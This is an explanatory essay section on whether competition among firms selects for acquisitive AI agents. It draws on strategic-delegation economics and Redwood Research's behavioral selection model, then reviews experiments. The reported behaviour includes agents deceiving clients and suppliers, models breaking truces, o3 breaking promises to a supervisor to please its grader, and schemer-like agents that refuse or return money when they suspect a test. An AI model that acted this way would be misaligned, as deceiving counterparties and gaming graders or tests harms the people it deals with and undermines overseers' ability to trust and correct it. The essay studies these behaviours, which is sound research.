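An owner may also knowingly choose a greedy agent. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, pointed out that a firm can earn more profit if its manager aims at something other than profit, because competitors adjust to the manager they face. Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out that owners who compete by choosing quantities would pay their managers more for extra output than that output adds to profit.

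The two retailers can show why. They sell the same product, and the more they stock between them, the lower the price:

price = 100 − total units

Each unit costs 40. Each retailer's purchasing agent decides how many units to order, and tries to maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

agent's aim = (weight × profit) + ((1 − weight) × revenue)

Profit is revenue minus cost, so this mixture counts revenue in full and multiplies cost by the weight on profit. An agent with a weight of 0.625 on profit acts as if each unit cost 0.625 × 40 = 25. Its best order is half of (100 − the cost it acts on − the order it expects from its rival).

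1. If both agents care only about profit, each orders 20 units. The price is 60, so each retailer makes 20 on each unit and earns 400.
2. Firm A switches to an agent that weights profit 0.625 and revenue 0.375. This agent orders 30 units, and firm B's agent responds by cutting its order to 15. The price falls to 55. Firm A earns 30 × 15 = 450 and firm B earns 15 × 15 = 225.
3. Firm B's owner does the same calculation. When each owner has chosen the best weights given the other's choice, both agents weight profit 0.7 and revenue 0.3. Each orders 24 units, the price is 52, and each firm earns 24 × 12 = 288.

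Firm A gains because firm B orders less. If firm B had kept ordering 20 units, firm A would have done best by ordering 20 as well. The greedy agent is useful to firm A because firm B knows the agent will order a lot whatever happens, and cuts its own order in response.

Both owners would be better off if neither did this, but either would lose out by being the only one to hold back. The table shows what happens if each can choose only between an agent whose only objective is profit and one with the 0.7 and 0.3 weights. Firm A's profit is listed first.

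| | Firm B's agent: profit only | Firm B's agent: 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's agent: profit only | 400 and 400 | 256 and 448 |
| Firm A's agent: 0.7 and 0.3 | 448 and 256 | 288 and 288 |

Firm A earns more with the greedier agent, whatever firm B does. Customers benefit because they get 48 units at a price of 52, instead of 40 at 60. Each agent now spends 960 on stock, up from 800, while each owner's profit has fallen by 28%.

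Owners who calculate the effect on their own profit would stop at these weights, but owners who copy the firm that earns more might not. If firm A switches to an agent with a weight of only 0.55 on profit, that agent orders 28 units and firm B's orders 22. Firm A's profit falls from 288 to 280, and firm B's falls to 220. A calculating owner would reject the change because it lowers firm A's profit, but an observer comparing the two retailers would see that firm A earns more and copy its agent. As long as the price is above 40, the firm that sells more earns more, so imitation could keep making agents more acquisitive until no firm earned a profit.

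Owners no longer profit from choosing a greedy agent if the firms compete by setting prices. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation makes firms that compete on quantity behave more like perfect competitors, and makes firms that compete on price behave more as if they were colluding. Suppose each retailer sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, with a unit cost of 40 as before. Two profit-maximising agents would charge 60 and earn 800 each. Each owner does best by choosing an agent that acts as if units cost about 43, which makes it slightly less keen on sales than its owner. Both retailers then charge about 62 and earn about 833 each. An agent that is eager to sell cuts its price, and the rival responds by cutting its own, whereas a rival competing on quantity would respond by producing less.

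Fershtman and Judd also found that owners distort their managers' aims less when they are uncertain about costs, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together. So markets don't always reward owners for choosing greedy agents, and predicting the effect for purchasing agents requires knowing how the retailers compete.

Even where the result holds, it covers only part of what an acquisitive disposition involves. The greedy agent raises its owner's profit if the rival hasn't adopted one too, and the rival bears much of the cost. But the agent is greedy for its firm's sales, as its owner wanted. The model doesn't imply that the agent would keep gathering budget or access once they stopped helping the firm.

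### Whether rivals can see the agent's aims

Strategic delegation works only if rivals know, or can work out, what kind of agent they face. If firm A secretly switches to the agent that gives profit a weight of 0.625, firm B's agent still expects firm A to order 20 and orders 20 itself. Firm A's agent then orders 27.5, which is too much to maximize profit. The price falls to 52.5, and firm A earns about 344 instead of the 400 it would have earned with an ordinary agent.

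Evolutionary economists have studied a version of this problem that has no owners. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) modelled a population whose members meet in random pairs and play a game. Each player's aims determine what it does, but its actual earnings determine whether its aims spread. If players cannot see each other's aims, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual earnings, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing its own action. In the retail example, that outcome is 20 units each, and a player gains nothing from having distorted aims.

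If players can see each other's aims, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other action would earn them more if both took it. For the two retailers, that would be the cartel's choice of 15 units each, for a profit of 450 each. Greedy agents earn each retailer only 288, even though rivals can see each other's aims in that case too. The results differ because Dekel and colleagues allow every possible aim, including cooperating with players who share the aim and punishing those who don't, while the delegation example allows only mixtures of profit and sales. When an agent's aims are visible, they matter to its rivals, but whether this favours greed or collusion depends on which aims are available.

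Dekel and colleagues found that most of their results hold even when players can almost never see each other's aims, but that inefficient equilibria, such as 20 units each, may stop being stable once there is any chance that aims will be seen. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) found more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. Selection by earnings therefore won't remove all such distortions, and this can remain true when opponents see the player's aims imperfectly.

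For AI agents, visibility probably depends on where the greed comes from. A retailer can rewrite a system prompt overnight without telling anyone, so its competitors have little reason to believe any claim about its contents. If the greed comes from a model that anyone can license, firm B can license it too and test how it bargains. Firm B may not need to test the model if it can see firm A's order each week. If its agent keeps responding to the previous week's order, firm A's order will drift towards 30 units and firm B's towards 15, even if firm B never learns why firm A buys so much. This takes time, and it works only if firm A sticks with the greedy agent while its early profits are below 400.

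### Different motives behind the same revenue

In the delegation example, the owner knows the weights in the agent's aim. A retailer that licenses a real model sees only the model's behaviour, and quite different aims can produce the same behaviour. In 2025, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the behavioral selection model, a way of thinking through which aims training will favour when it can act only on behaviour.

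Training gives more influence to patterns that raise the training score. One can therefore predict whether it will favour a motive by working out which actions the motive would lead to and how far those actions would cause the motive to be kept. "Motive" here is only a summary of behaviour. An AI "seeks" something if it tends to choose actions it predicts will lead to that thing, whatever the mechanism inside.

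Three purchasing agents show why the answer can be a tie:

- One follows instructions. It buys good stock because the retailer asked it to.
- One seeks the measure of success. It buys good stock because that raises the revenue figure by which its manager judges it. Mallen calls this kind of AI a fitness-seeker, or a reward-seeker if the measure is the reward in training.
- One wants influence for later ends, such as lasting control of the supply contracts. It buys good stock because the retailer would replace an agent that didn't. Mallen calls this kind a schemer.

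If each agent earns $2 million, the retailer has no reason to keep one over another, so the covariance between motive and copying is zero. Mallen adds that an agent with a bundle of narrow habits and no overall aim could earn just as much.

The agents tie only while doing the job properly is the best way to raise the measure. If the retailer's revenue figure includes goods that customers later return, an agent can raise it by stocking products that sell quickly but soon break. The agent that follows instructions might then earn $2 million on paper while the others earn $2.1 million, so choosing by revenue would count against the agent the retailer wants. The retailer could instead exclude returned goods from the figure. A developer with the same problem in training could also tell the model that the shortcut is allowed, so that the model can take it without learning to disobey.

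Only the agent that wants influence for later ends is acquisitive almost by definition, because influence helps with nearly any of them. The agent that seeks the measure will gather resources while they raise it, and may then lose interest. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives of this type. Reward-seeking is expected because it is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning, and the same is true of other motives, such as a desire to remain influential after training. An AI with that desire might give up some reward now to avoid being retrained, and is much closer to being acquisitive.

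### What decides between motives when revenue cannot

The outcome depends partly on where training starts. A language model first learns to predict human text, and later training by reward modifies what it learned. Many current models probably finish training without finding some tricks that would have raised their scores, so their behaviour stays closer to the text they imitated. If that text clearly depicts a helpful assistant, the model begins reward training closer to following instructions.

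Other considerations favour different motives. A single general aim may take up less of the network than hundreds of separate habits, which favours seeking the measure or wanting influence. A great many possible later ends can all lead to wanting influence, so that motive has more ways to arise. But an AI with such an end has to work out each time that doing its job will help it later, and training may favour motives that produce the same action more quickly. Mallen expects these starting tendencies to matter a good deal, because developers don't train models until their behaviour is perfect. But nobody has reliably estimated their size, so at present they support guesses more than predictions.

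Developers can also test for motives by creating situations where the three agents would behave differently. In one kind of test, the developer credibly offers the AI a high score for doing something the developer plainly doesn't want.

| Motive | Ordinary order | Offer of a high score for breaking a rule | Spare access to accounts and no sign of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Buys good stock | Refuses | Leaves it alone |
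| Raise the measure of success | Buys good stock | Accepts | Leaves it alone, unless using it would raise the measure |
| Gain influence for later ends | Buys good stock | Refuses, to avoid being retrained | Takes it |

The offer catches an agent that seeks the measure, but an agent that wants influence for later ends will refuse if it guesses that it is being tested. If developers retrain or discard every model that accepts, they may get more models that follow instructions, or more that are good at passing tests. Developers could tell the two kinds apart by leaving spare access available, but only if the agent believes that nobody is checking. An agent that often wrongly believes it is unobserved will reveal itself, so the tests should work better on less capable models. Developers who retrain a model until it passes also risk teaching it to recognise tests.

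A good result before installation may not last, either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that motives that start out selfish but unambitious can become coordinated and long-term during deployment, for example through notes or other context that many copies of a model share. If firm A's agents keep a common file of buying tips, a tip such as "ask for next year's budget now, before finance reviews it" could spread to every agent that reads the file, even though the model's weights haven't changed since the developer tested them.

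Variety in training may also matter. In a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely to win out, provided that it earns more on average than task-specific skills and carries over between tasks at least as well.

A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 practice tasks. If they are all purchasing orders, a trick that works only in purchasing could earn a reward on up to 10,000 tasks, as many as a general strategy like working out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads the tasks evenly over 100 kinds of job, a trick that works in only one kind could earn a reward on at most 100 tasks, while the general strategy could still earn one on up to 10,000.

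Following instructions is a general strategy too, though, so variety alone doesn't favour the AI that seeks the measure. That AI would gain an advantage on jobs where disobeying instructions earns a higher score, and a developer with 100 kinds of job has more scoring rules to get right than a developer with one. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present trait selection decomposition, a way of measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They want it to give people a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. Evidence from real training runs is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured a rise in reward-seeking, but vigji (2026) found no such rise when trying the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo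 a reward seeker?*

If the prediction about variety is right, the pursuit of profit could affect agents' motives well before a retailer compares any of them. A developer earns more from a model it can sell to retailers, law firms and hospitals, so it has a commercial reason to train on many kinds of work. A retailer that preferred a model trained only on purchasing would have to find a developer willing to make one for a much smaller market, and would probably pay more for it.

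## What experiments with competing AI agents have found

Researchers have begun to make AI agents compete and to record how the agents' behaviour changes. Several experiments test a step in the argument that acquisitive AI would become common if firms chose between acquisitive and modest agents, but none so far has had firms make that choice.

### Evolving prompts in a market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, let system prompts evolve while keeping everything else about the agents the same. Each market had 20 agents, all running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In every round the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The market worked like this:

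1. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.
2. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs the agent 500 units. In another, mistakes are free, but the agent pays one unit for every token it writes. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)
3. An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market.
4. A new agent replaces it. To make the new agent's prompt, Claude rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random.

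The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan around the rule. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, with these average results:

| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

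Most of the original agents were bound to fail in either market. An agent needs to be right at least 80% of the time to break even in the market where errors cost 500 units. In the market where tokens cost money, an agent that writes 309 tokens to earn 100 units goes bankrupt in its fifth round. The prompts that spread in this second market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", which stopped the model from working through the problem in writing. The model then usually got the answer wrong, but the market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

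Accuracy fell in that market even though nothing rewarded inaccuracy. Accuracy was a correlated trait, meaning that it changed because it was tied to a trait under selection, in this case token use. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 in the neutral market, which had no selection, so the link comes from the model rather than from competition.

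The neutral market tested the effect of rewriting alone. It had no payments, and in each round the program replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but Claude may tend to write prompts that encourage careful work. In Price's equation, such a tendency is part of δ, the difference between an agent and its copies.

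How much of the change in accuracy can be credited to selection depends on the baseline. Compared with the first round, fines raised accuracy by 57 points and token charges lowered it by 27. Compared with the end of the neutral market, fines raised it by 27 points and token charges lowered it by 57. The neutral comparison probably understates the effect of fines, because rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy in the market with fines, which replaced an average of only 0.74 agents a round, than in the neutral market, which replaced two.

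Pilgrim and colleagues say that their useless, low-compute agents resemble the selfish agents Hendrycks described. But their agents were not acquisitive, since they used about half as much computing as their ancestors and sought nothing beyond their pay.

The agents also owned their balances, so each was in effect both the worker and the firm. The experiment has no deployer who could take the profit or notice that 90% of the answers were wrong, and it can't separate selection between firms from selection within them. Pilgrim and colleagues do suggest that the replacement rule could represent principals who drop prompts that fail and copy ones that work.

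A researcher could check without running a market whether acquisitiveness is tied to something firms pay for, such as persistence in haggling. They would score several hundred varied prompts for the savings each produces and for any needless requests for money or access that result.

### Winning customers by deceiving them

In two other studies, models became less honest as they got better at winning customers. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities and costs, and its only goal was to win. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' public claims, and an auditor, who could check those claims against the profiles. After a session, the bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

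Among bidders with no explicit permission to deceive, the rewriting raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim also rose, by 12 to 20 percentage points depending on the model.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Their experiment could not show this, because no agent replaced another and each rewrote its instructions only once. Deception also did not emerge during the experiment, since every model already deceived the client in at least 84% of sessions before any rewriting. The rate then rose by only 4 to 8 points. Some of the extra wins may have come from better pitches rather than more deception.

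The study also had no fully honest bidder for comparison. After Ying and colleagues steered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewriting towards honesty, the model won every contract but still made about five deceptive claims per session.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights instead of their prompts. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained each model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second form of training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

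With the second form of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was the share of Llama's social media posts containing disinformation, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while the posts became more popular.

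In El and Zou's sales experiment, the form of training that produced a 6.3% gain in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Their headline result pairs that gain with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, which came from a different form of training. The trained Llama's persuasiveness seems to carry over to real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

In both studies, the customer made the choice and could not check the claims. The results are good evidence that competition can spread conduct that harms someone other than the firm, but weak evidence about acquisitiveness, because an agent that lies to win a contract may not seek extra budget or access after winning it.

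### Generous agents that end up richer

Selecting the richest agents does not always favour greed. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each and told them to finish with as many as possible. The agents met in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. Donors could see how their partners had recently treated others. The richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

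When an agent gives away 10 units, a rival receives 20, so a generous agent falls behind unless others reward it. But if every donor always gave everything it had, the average holding would rise from 10 units to 30,720.

The result depended on the model. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer over the generations, while those running on GPT-4o became stingier and those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Even with Claude, generosity took hold in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away at least 50% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two.

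Vallinder and Hughes think generous agents were more likely to survive because Claude's strategies punished stingy partners. But they couldn't rule out that Claude tends to write a more generous strategy when asked for a new one, the kind of bias that Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral market can detect. Each run also used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether stingy agents would have exploited Claude's agents in a market with several models.

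These models are now two years old, and newer ones may play differently. The experiment is still a counterexample to the idea that keeping the richest agents must make a population greedier. It is weaker evidence about deployers, because the agents kept their winnings instead of earning them for a user.

### Loyalty to users and the use of shared resources

Even agents that serve their users faithfully can produce a poor result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for adding code to a shared project.

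The teams did worse in all four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

Loyalty seems an obvious explanation, with each agent grabbing what it can for its own user. If that were enough, the agents should have taken too much, and it should have been hard to close the gap while each user kept a separate agent. Neither was generally true:

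- Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 members to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.
- Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, yet their teams still achieved less than half of what the coordinator did.
- Adding a team lead, told to rank jobs by value, lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator.
- In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

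Unread messages caused many of the failures in group orders and bookings. Users' special requests were nearly always delivered to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had read them in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that forced the agent to read its messages first, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the check.

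Agents' loyalty to their own users may still contribute to the teams' lower results. Agents overrode another user's request at least once in 65% to 77% of the group orders and bookings, though Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that this lowered the teams' results. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, but the runs where this happened usually scored higher.

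Another possible cause is that agents running on the same model tend to react alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. The groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, so the groups differed only in how well their choices fitted together. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar failure among simulated drivers who all received the same warning.

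Delegation can also help a group. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), groups of people who acted through agents reached a shared goal more often than groups who played directly.

Loyalty alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. A cleaner test would keep the agents separate but tell each one to serve all the users. Any remaining shortfall against the coordinator would come from dividing the work, and any improvement over the ordinary teams would come from removing loyalty to a single user. None of these studies copied successful agents, so they are evidence about how groups behave, not about what competition selects.

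### AI-run shops and simulated businesses

Project Vend does have a deployer. It is a real shop in the offices of the developer Anthropic, run by versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The system prompt for the first phase, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, gave the model the task of generating profits, so any profit-seeking was instructed. The shop lost money anyway, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

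Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase of an AI-run shop, which used newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes many of the shop's problems to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

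The shopkeeper came closest to grabbing authority when it responded to a report of shoplifting by trying to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It backed down after another employee pointed out that it couldn't hire people. Anthropic replaced the shopkeeper's model and changed its tools and instructions during the same phase, so we can't tell from the higher profits which change caused them, or whether the newer models were more acquisitive.

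AI agents have behaved much worse when running simulated shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, according to TechFeed, and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can send one another emails and money.

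Claude Opus 5 has earned an average of $11,182 when running the business alone. In the Arena in July 2026, it earned about $7,000, placing second behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals. GPT broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices might be illegal, but later proposed similar arrangements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

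If a deployer chose models by their earnings, would it end up with the worst-behaved ones? The evidence is mixed:

- Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less.
- Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier conduct. But in slides from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5.
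- Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The source is Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

Competition itself may make AI agents behave worse. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports worse misconduct in the competitive Arena than in the solo test. It adds that the models knew they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what they would do in a real shop.

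Andon Labs calls some of the earlier Claude models' behaviour power-seeking. But the models had instructions to maximise the balance, and the money went into the account of the business they were running. An owner might object to a model lying to suppliers and still want the extra profit it brought in.

An AI system would make a gain that no principal wanted if it moved money where the owner couldn't reach it, or kept growing its budget after the final score was settled. Vending-Bench cannot show the second, because every extra dollar raises the score until the simulation ends. In this test, an acquisitive model and a model that only follows its instructions would both have reason to collect as much money as possible.

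An AI agent can have its principal's approval even when it buys something for itself. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents traded on behalf of employees, one agent bought 19 ping pong balls as a gift to itself after its user told it that it could buy one thing for under $5.

### Reward-seeking that grows during training

Selection also happens during a developer's training process, before any deployer is involved. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and left out safety training. They tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed would be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

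Obedient models and reward-seekers behave alike when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so Højmark and colleagues created a conflict between the two. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

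| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

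This is stronger evidence about motives than high scores are, because the documents changed what the model believed the grader wanted while the task stayed the same. But it doesn't show that the model became more acquisitive, because Højmark and colleagues' measure deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, such as future influence.

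### The missing experiment

The table sets out what each study could have selected.

| Study | What changed or spread | Who or what selected | Trait measured | Acquisitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Bankruptcy and profit | Accuracy and token use | No |
| Ying and colleagues | Each agent's own instructions | The agent, after seeing whether the client chose it | Deception | No |
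| El and Zou | Weights | A simulated audience | Misrepresentation and other harmful content | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | A rule that kept the richest half | Generosity | Only within the assigned game |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Nothing | Nobody | Value achieved by the group | No |
| Anthropic, Project Vend | Models, tools and instructions | Anthropic | Shop performance | No |
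| Andon Labs, Vending-Bench | Nothing | Nobody | Final balance and conduct | Only as instructed |
| Højmark and colleagues | Weights | The grader in training | Reward-seeking | Not necessarily |

None of them lets deployers choose among models on revenue alone and then checks what the survivors do when acquisition has stopped helping the deployer. An experiment that did so could go as follows:

1. Make several dozen fine-tuned versions of one open model that differ in how readily they ask for money and access. With only a handful of commercial models, the winner might win because of skill or speed.
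2. Give each of 20 simulated retailers a mixture of these versions as purchasing agents. The retailers own the accounts and can withdraw any budget.
3. After each simulated season, have every retailer replace its lowest-earning agents with copies of its highest-earning ones. The retailers see revenue and nothing else, and those that earn more install more agents.
4. Run a neutral version in which the retailers replace agents at random and all grow at the same rate.
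5. Give the survivors a task for which extra resources are useless, such as writing a delivery schedule after the firm has bought all its stock. Leave spare budget and access to payroll records within reach.

Suppose 20% of the original agents take the spare budget, compared with 30% of the survivors in the neutral version and 50% of those chosen for revenue. Choosing on revenue would then account for about 20 points of the 30-point rise. The experiment would need more than ten runs, since ten were too few for Pilgrim and colleagues to tell whether a 29-point change in their neutral market was due to chance. Because each retailer has its own agents and accounts, researchers could also calculate how much of the change came from differences in growth between firms and how much from choices within them.

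The final test has to distinguish an agent that wants the budget from one that thinks holding it will improve its revenue figures. Højmark and colleagues' method could help. The researchers would train one copy of each surviving agent on documents saying that the owner wants unused money back but the revenue measure rewards keeping it, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse.

| Agent's motive | Owner wants the money back, measure rewards keeping it | Owner wants it kept, measure rewards returning it |
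|---|---|---|
| Follow the owner | Returns it | Keeps it |
| Raise the measure | Keeps it | Returns it |
| Acquire resources | Keeps it | Keeps it |

As with other tests of motives, an acquisitive agent that suspected a test could pass it, here by returning the money both times.

Cost is a practical obstacle to running this kind of experiment with simulated businesses. According to TechFeed, one simulated year of Vending-Bench uses 60 to 100 million tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment involved 15,000 turns by individual agents, so replacing each arithmetic problem with a simulated year of business would take between 0.9 and 1.5 trillion tokens. Simulating shorter periods and using a small open model would make the experiment much cheaper, but a small model might not find ways of acquiring resources that a stronger one would use.

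## Checking who controls copying, and what changes if humans lose control

In the experiments where agents replaced one another, people wrote the rule for choosing which ones to copy. In the retail case, a manager decides. Farmers and dog owners have chosen which animals to breed for thousands of years, and have often made them tamer. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this history.

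### Domesticated AI

Lewontin's three conditions apply no matter who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as survival in a forest. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from breeding. All three conditions hold, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, so an argument that infers selfishness from Lewontin's conditions alone is missing a premise.

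In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich say the missing premise is that selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the winners. Under blind selection, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources leaves more descendants in almost any environment. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but argue that it determines which traits spread. Darwin drew the same contrast when he wrote that "Man selects only for his own good".

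Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Both are matters of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Current AI is much closer to full domestication. People at OpenAI decided to train and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild. Developers also try to weed out models that seem selfish or deceitful, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

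The genes behind a cocker spaniel's floppy ears have spread because people find the ears cute. Boudry and Friederich think it is misleading to call such a domesticated population selfish, or to say that its genes manipulate breeders, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Hendrycks's behavioural definition of selfishness is misleading in the same way. A purchasing agent that spreads because retailers like its low prices may be selfish only in the sense that floppy ears are.

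Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing. Likewise, if firm A keeps its more acquisitive agents because they earn more, its agents will become more acquisitive even though humans control every copy. The comparison with dogs therefore shows that meeting Lewontin's conditions need not produce selfishness, but it leaves open whether profit favours acquisitive agents.

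### The record of aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because of better engineering, regulation and passengers who care about safety. An airline with a bad safety record can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

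Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that competing suppliers would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Its effect on the spread of weapons is less clear. Some early civilian programmes supported weapons programmes, but governments have also used civilian nuclear assistance as leverage to keep countries from building bombs.

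These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but the conditions were favourable. Airline customers are also the people who die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to demand safety, and crashes are hard to hide. When a retailer's purchasing agent misleads a small supplier, the retailer is the customer, but the supplier bears the loss and may never find out. Nuclear safety owed a lot to regulation, so it is better evidence that governments can make a technology safe than that markets will. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think the nuclear rules became strict enough to hold the industry back.

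AI may also be harder to regulate because it has so many uses. Regulators can list the ways a reactor core might melt, but nobody can do the same for all the harms a general-purpose AI system might cause. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use also brings more kinds of testing, and they see no reason why any of it would favour selfish systems.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

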